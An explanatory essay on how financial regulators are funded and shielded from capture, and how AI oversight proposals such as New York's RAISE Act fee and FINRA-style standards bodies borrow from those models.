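The *Slaughter* decision left open whether the president can directly remove inferior officers, whose work other officials supervise. PCAOB members are inferior officers, but the answer may not matter much to them, since a president who can dismiss SEC commissioners could dismiss any who refuse to remove board members.

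After these rulings, self-funding gives little protection from a determined president. A new agency head can cut rates, as at the OCC, or stop bringing cases. But the rulings changed less than they might seem to, because presidents already gained control of commissions by filling vacancies, and dismissal lets them do it faster. Kruly cites a finding by the professors Neal Devins and David Lewis that, from Harding to George W. Bush, presidents gained a majority on each independent commission in every case but one, typically within nine or ten months.

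Secure funding still protects a regulator from shutdowns and from firms that lobby for budget cuts. It also lets the staff keep working if their leader wants them to. And it may force a president who wants a weaker regulator to dismiss someone publicly, which Barkow notes can hurt the president politically.

### Whether firms that pay more get gentler supervision

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Fees could cause it if the regulator is lenient with firms to protect its income. This is hard to test by comparing banks, because the banks that pay the most are also the largest, and supervisors have other reasons to treat large banks differently.

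Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, dealt with this by using kinks in bank fee schedules, the asset sizes at which the marginal rate changes. In the OCC's 2026 schedule, for example, an extra million dollars of assets adds $65.96 to the fee of a bank just below $100 million and $42.87 to the fee of one just above. A bank with $101 million in assets is otherwise much like one with $99 million. If the relation between size and strictness also changes at the kinks, fees are the most likely cause.

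Their working paper found that higher fees led to more lenient supervision. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim, but it comes from small differences in fees among banks near a kink in the fee schedule. It can't show how a regulator behaves when a bank that pays a large part of its budget threatens to leave.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a cleaner experiment to study a different question: whether state and federal examiners rate the same bank differently. Under the 1994 Riegle Act, they take turns examining state-chartered banks on a fixed rotation of 12 or 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise from the FDIC. Because the rotation doesn't depend on the bank's condition, a consistent difference in ratings has to come from the examiners. State-chartered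 banks made up about 80% of US commercial banks during the study and held 38% of the assets.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also tidied up their accounts before federal exams, so the true gap is probably larger than measured.

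The leniency seems to have done harm. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures. Their banks were also less likely to repay the government aid they received in the 2008 financial crisis, and when banks there failed, the FDIC sold their assets at bigger discounts.

In the 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attribute state examiners' leniency to weak local economies, with unemployment having the largest effect, and to state agencies' lack of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. An early draft gave a different partial explanation, capture by industry. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) summarized that idea as states catering to banks whose fees they rely on.

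The study therefore shows that the choice of regulator affects how strictly the same rules are applied to the same bank, but not that fees are the reason, because state and federal agencies differ in many ways besides funding. The finding about resources supports secure funding, since a regulator that can't afford good examiners may be lenient without being captured.

### When a bank can choose its regulator

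A bank can change which agency collects its supervision fee by changing its charter. Losing one of the largest banks would cost the OCC as much in fees as losing thousands of small ones, so the OCC has a reason to accommodate the largest.

Barkow documents a case where this kind of pressure affected policy. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw federal savings associations, or "thrifts", until Congress abolished it after the 2008 crisis. Assessments funded both the OTS and the OCC, and a lender could choose between them or take a state charter. To attract lenders, both agencies used their authority to override state consumer protection laws for the institutions they chartered. This made a federal charter more valuable to lenders at little expense to the agencies, but borrowers lost the protection of those state laws.

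The OTS was also the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on delayed action caused by inconsistencies between OTS and FDIC oversight. The OTS had an incentive to hold back to protect its fees, but this finding doesn't prove that it did.

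Banks do switch between state and national charters. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back during the years that Agarwal and colleagues studied. They also found that the gap between state and federal ratings was related to banks' choices about which states to enter. Some scholars doubt that agencies compete for charters, and others welcome the competition because it lets a bank escape a heavy-handed regulator.

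The FDIC is less exposed to this pressure because a bank owes its premium under either charter. A public company can't avoid the PCAOB's fee by choosing another regulator either, although it could in principle do so by leaving the public markets. Fee funding is most dangerous when a firm can pay a different regulator instead and carry on the same business.

### Capture through legislators, and the proposed safeguards

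Funding a regulator through appropriations doesn't remove firms' influence over it, because they can lobby the legislators who vote on its budget. When Congress created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 1992, Fannie Mae lobbied for the agency to be funded by annual appropriations, presumably because that arrangement suited it. Sovern, writing in defense of the CFPB's funding, quotes Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner's book *Reckless Endangerment* (2011) on the result: "The overseer would have to beg for money to operate." Congress made the successor agency self-funded.

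Firms can also influence officials through their careers, however the agency is funded. Barkow describes how the SEC, which Congress funds through appropriations, failed to act on widespread trading abuses in mutual funds until New York's attorney general brought a case. Experts on the SEC blamed the revolving door between the agency and private law practice, which made officials reluctant to cause trouble.

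Barkow's safeguards therefore go beyond funding. She favors compulsory fees, but only where firms can't escape them by switching regulators. She also recommends expertise requirements for appointees and limits on their later jobs. Some agencies already have similar rules. Members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission can't own substantial stock in manufacturers of consumer products, and two of the PCAOB's five members must be certified public accountants. Barkow also wants other enforcers, such as state attorneys general, to be able to act when the main regulator doesn't, and agencies to produce information that makes their public mission more visible. DeMuth and Greve want Congress to make agencies publish systematic accounts of what they raise and how they spend it.

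Since *Slaughter*, Congress has fewer ways to protect a regulator from the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which could require the support of at least one member from the other party. Both would make the agency slower. A quorum rule would also let a president easily idle the agency by dismissing enough members and nominating no replacements.

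## How AI laws and proposals use these models

AI oversight proposals have borrowed the structure of these financial regulators more often than their funding. New York is an exception because it has enacted a charge on AI developers, though the one-sentence clause that creates the charge leaves out the hardest part.

### New York's charge on large frontier developers

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act puts an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments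 of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the department assesses only large frontier developers, "in pro rata shares", for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer qualifies as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The word "assess" and the choice of department come from bank regulation, but the calculation is closer to the PCAOB's. The department divides a set cost among the developers, so the office gets no extra money when AI revenue rises.

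The act doesn't name an assessment base, so the shares could be in proportion to almost anything. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and four developers qualify:

| Developer's group revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2.5 million | $7.4 million |
| $50 billion | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| $20 billion | $2.5 million | $0.7 million |
| $0.6 billion | $2.5 million | $22,000 |

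The smallest developer pays about 113 times as much under equal shares as under revenue shares. An equal share would be 0.4% of its revenue and about 0.001% of the largest developer's. Under equal shares, a fifth developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would go from paying nothing to paying $2 million, whereas a company that just crosses the PCAOB's size threshold owes about $400.

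Revenue is a better base, but the fee would depend on which revenue is counted. The $500 million threshold includes affiliates, so if the department reused that measure, Google would pay on its advertising revenue too, while an independent lab would pay only on AI revenue. Counting only AI revenue would fix this, but companies would have to separate it in their accounts and could classify some of it as other revenue. Computing power used in training may track risk more closely than revenue does, but it is harder for an outsider to verify. Section 1429 lets the office write regulations to implement the act, so it can choose the measure without new legislation.

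The act also has no cap on the charge, no reserve and no rule for returning a surplus, and it doesn't say who approves the office's budget. The legislature probably keeps that power, because article VII of the state constitution lets New York spend money from its treasury, or from any fund it manages, only under an appropriation. If that requirement applies here, New York would have adopted the industry charge without the budgetary independence. The arrangement would resemble the FCC's fees, which industry pays but Congress controls.

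A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. If a firm pays late, the office can hold a hearing and levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the debt itself or an additional penalty of the same amount. A separate fine of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false disclosure statements, not late payment, and would come to only $365,000 a year. The ban on operating is the only sanction that would matter to a $200 billion company, but the act sets out no procedure for enforcing it.

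### Overseeing the auditors of AI companies

If private auditors check AI companies, each company will usually choose and pay its own auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, so several proposals use the PCAOB as a model.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that the institutions around auditors also mattered, including a board to oversee the auditors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, drew on financial auditing in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which recommended guidelines for AI auditors and independent evaluation of high-risk systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four levels of assurance,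 from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that could withstand deception by the company.

These proposals mainly borrow the PCAOB's structure, in which a body outside the industry sets standards for auditors and checks their work. The accounting support fee plays little part in the arguments for them. The NTIA wanted federal agencies to invest in staff and technical tools, which would normally require appropriations.

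Copying the PCAOB's fee as well would be awkward, because the same few AI labs would pay both the auditors and the auditors' overseer. The PCAOB has too many payers to depend on any one of them.

One way around this is to have the labs pay for audits but not choose the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central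 pool. But the payment arrangement would be easy to copy in AI, where a fee on developers could fund the pool and an overseer could assign the auditors.

### How FINRA differs from the PCAOB

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that polices brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. Members pay fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. So FINRA's money comes from the firms it inspects and fines, while the PCAOB's comes mostly from audit firms' clients.

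FINRA has more freedom from the SEC than the PCAOB does, and the industry has more influence over it. The SEC appoints all five PCAOB members and approves the PCAOB's budget every year. FINRA's own board sets its budget, and the SEC reviews changes to FINRA's fees much as it reviews FINRA's other rules. Industry representatives sit on that board, although public governors must outnumber them, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026).

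Critics say this influence affects FINRA's conduct, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said its fines are too low. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it sells advice to securities litigators, and FINRA may have been slow to use a new power for reasons other than its dependence on fees. The complaints are a reason for caution, but they are weaker evidence than the studies of bank examiners.

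### The proposals for a FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modeled on FINRA. Labs would at first voluntarily share models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

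Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need scarce technical staff and a lot of computing power. He adopted FINRA's principle that the regulated firms pay, but he didn't propose a base or formula for the fees, or say who would approve the budget. His body would also choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is "Frontier-class". If only frontier labs paid, the body would therefore decide who funded it, and it could add payers by lowering a threshold.

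The idea quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, Kahn reported. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House was then reviewing the plan, and it was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

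Kahn's stated reason for choosing the SEC is that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. That isn't quite right, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures trading and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees another for power grid reliability. But each of these arrangements rests on a statute specific to its industry, and one for AI would too. An executive order could set up a voluntary body, but it couldn't make unwilling labs pay for it.

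The administration did not issue the executive order because a draft failed to win enough support internally, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The news site The Information reported that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to the Chinese journalist 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

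OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan gave the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies planned to start it without government oversight and hoped to do so by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

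The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. Its organizers hadn't agreed on whether it should also test models itself, which a center in the Commerce Department already does to some extent. They also hadn't settled the membership rules, so it wasn't yet clear who would share its costs.

In this form, the plan leaves out much of what makes FINRA a regulator. Brokerages have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A lab that disliked one of the new authority's findings could presumably resign and stop funding it.

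Such a body is a particularly doubtful choice for certifying auditors, because the companies being audited would fund the organization that decides who may audit them. The accounting profession had a similar arrangement before 2002, when a section of its professional association funded its Public Oversight Board. In May 2000, that section told the board it wouldn't pay for special reviews of whether audit firms were following independence rules. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, and Congress created the PCAOB that July.

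### Objections and replies

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body that reports to the SEC could be reasonable, but they object to letting industry pay for all of it. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them.

The proposal would split the work by source of money. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the standards. Labs could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. The proposal would also put each lab's multiyear funding and its grant of access to models in a single agreement, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw either one. The single agreement is the most useful idea for anyone drafting a voluntary scheme, because it deals directly with the threat to resign. The split is harder to put into practice,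 because the proposal doesn't identify a source for the non-industry money, and appropriations would bring back the risks that self-funding is meant to avoid.

In his essay, Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and he expected the body eventually to write its own secret tests instead of relying on the labs' help. Secret tests would make it harder for labs to tune their models to pass, but they wouldn't stop labs from cutting the budget of a body whose tests they kept failing.

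In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Roosevelt Institute), Steele (2026) accepts a self-regulatory body as one part of AI regulation but not as a substitute for public oversight. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis would reply that his scheme exempts startups and academics whose models aren't at the frontier, and that any organization can join by building a model that meets the benchmarks.

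But newcomers would join under rules their competitors wrote. According to 李, the organizers didn't expect Meta and many open-source developers to join the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry already feared this would create a barrier to entry. Steele's worry seems justified for the labs' own version, but less so for a public body with independent members.

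Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about the president's influence over an AI regulator than about the industry's. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. He says this applies to the Treasury plan too, and describes its overseer as a Treasury official, not the SEC. He would prefer an independent body that writes standards and a corps of auditors who check that labs follow them.

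His model is international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies set up a committee to write these in 1973 and ran it until a new board replaced it in 2001. The new board's full-time members gave up their firm affiliations and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The US equivalent, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has a similar design.

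This design is good for limiting industry's influence, but it depends on the government more than Gadinis suggests. By his own account, the club reformed because the SEC refused to recognize its rules until it did. FASB's money also comes from a compulsory fee on issuers, under the same section 109 that funds the PCAOB, and the SEC reviews that fee every year. An AI standards board would need a similar law to avoid relying on donations or voluntary payments from the labs, but that law would again make it depend partly on officials whom the president can dismiss.

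Some supporters of the FINRA model defend it mainly as the best option available. Kahn doubts that it is the right model but thinks it may be the closest thing to AI regulation that the current administration will allow. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a clear and precise plan for making them mandatory. Such a plan would also need to cover funding, because if testing became mandatory while funding stayed voluntary, the tested firms would control the budget.

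### Where AI differs from finance

AI regulators would collect fees from very few companies. The advocacy group ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* covers only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". In the New York example, the largest of four developers pays 74% of a revenue-based charge. By contrast, if the whole market were worth $67 trillion, a company worth $5 trillion would pay about 7% of the issuers' part of the PCAOB's fee.

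The four developers could easily afford a budget as large as the PCAOB's $362 million, which would take 0.13% of their combined revenue. But a single firm's decision to leave could open a large gap in the budget. If the charge is compulsory and covers a fixed cost, the remaining firms must cover the departing firm's share. Without the largest developer, the second-largest would see its bill rise from $1.8 million to $7.1 million, which would give it a strong reason to insist that its rival stay in the scheme. A voluntary body has no such protection and would lose the money.

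AI also lacks a clear equivalent of the PCAOB's issuers, who pay for inspections that protect their own shareholders. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have used it or invested in its developer. Taxpayers are the closest match to the people at risk, but charging them means returning to appropriations.

ControlAI, a campaign group, avoids this problem by borrowing from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead. It suggests that fees on regulated firms could fund a US AI regulator, as they do at the FDA, and proposes that the regulator license frontier developers. Drug companies pay the FDA partly because they want a decision that lets them sell a product. A license would give AI developers a similar reason to pay, and so would the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan. But the firms would then also want quick approvals, and Congress would still have some control over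 the spending, since the FDA can spend its user fees only as appropriations acts allow.

The FDIC's model is the hardest to transfer. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a threshold for regulation but doesn't specify who would receive a payout or how much. There is also no long record of such incidents from which to calculate a premium. New York's office may begin to build one, since it will receive incident reports from 2027 and publish yearly summaries from 2028, but many reported incidents may cause no loss that an insurer could price.

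With so few AI developers, it would also be much harder to charge the surviving firms after a disaster, as the FDIC did in 2023. If the largest developer in the New York example collapsed after causing a loss equal to the FDIC's $16.3 billion, the other three would owe 23% of a year's revenue.
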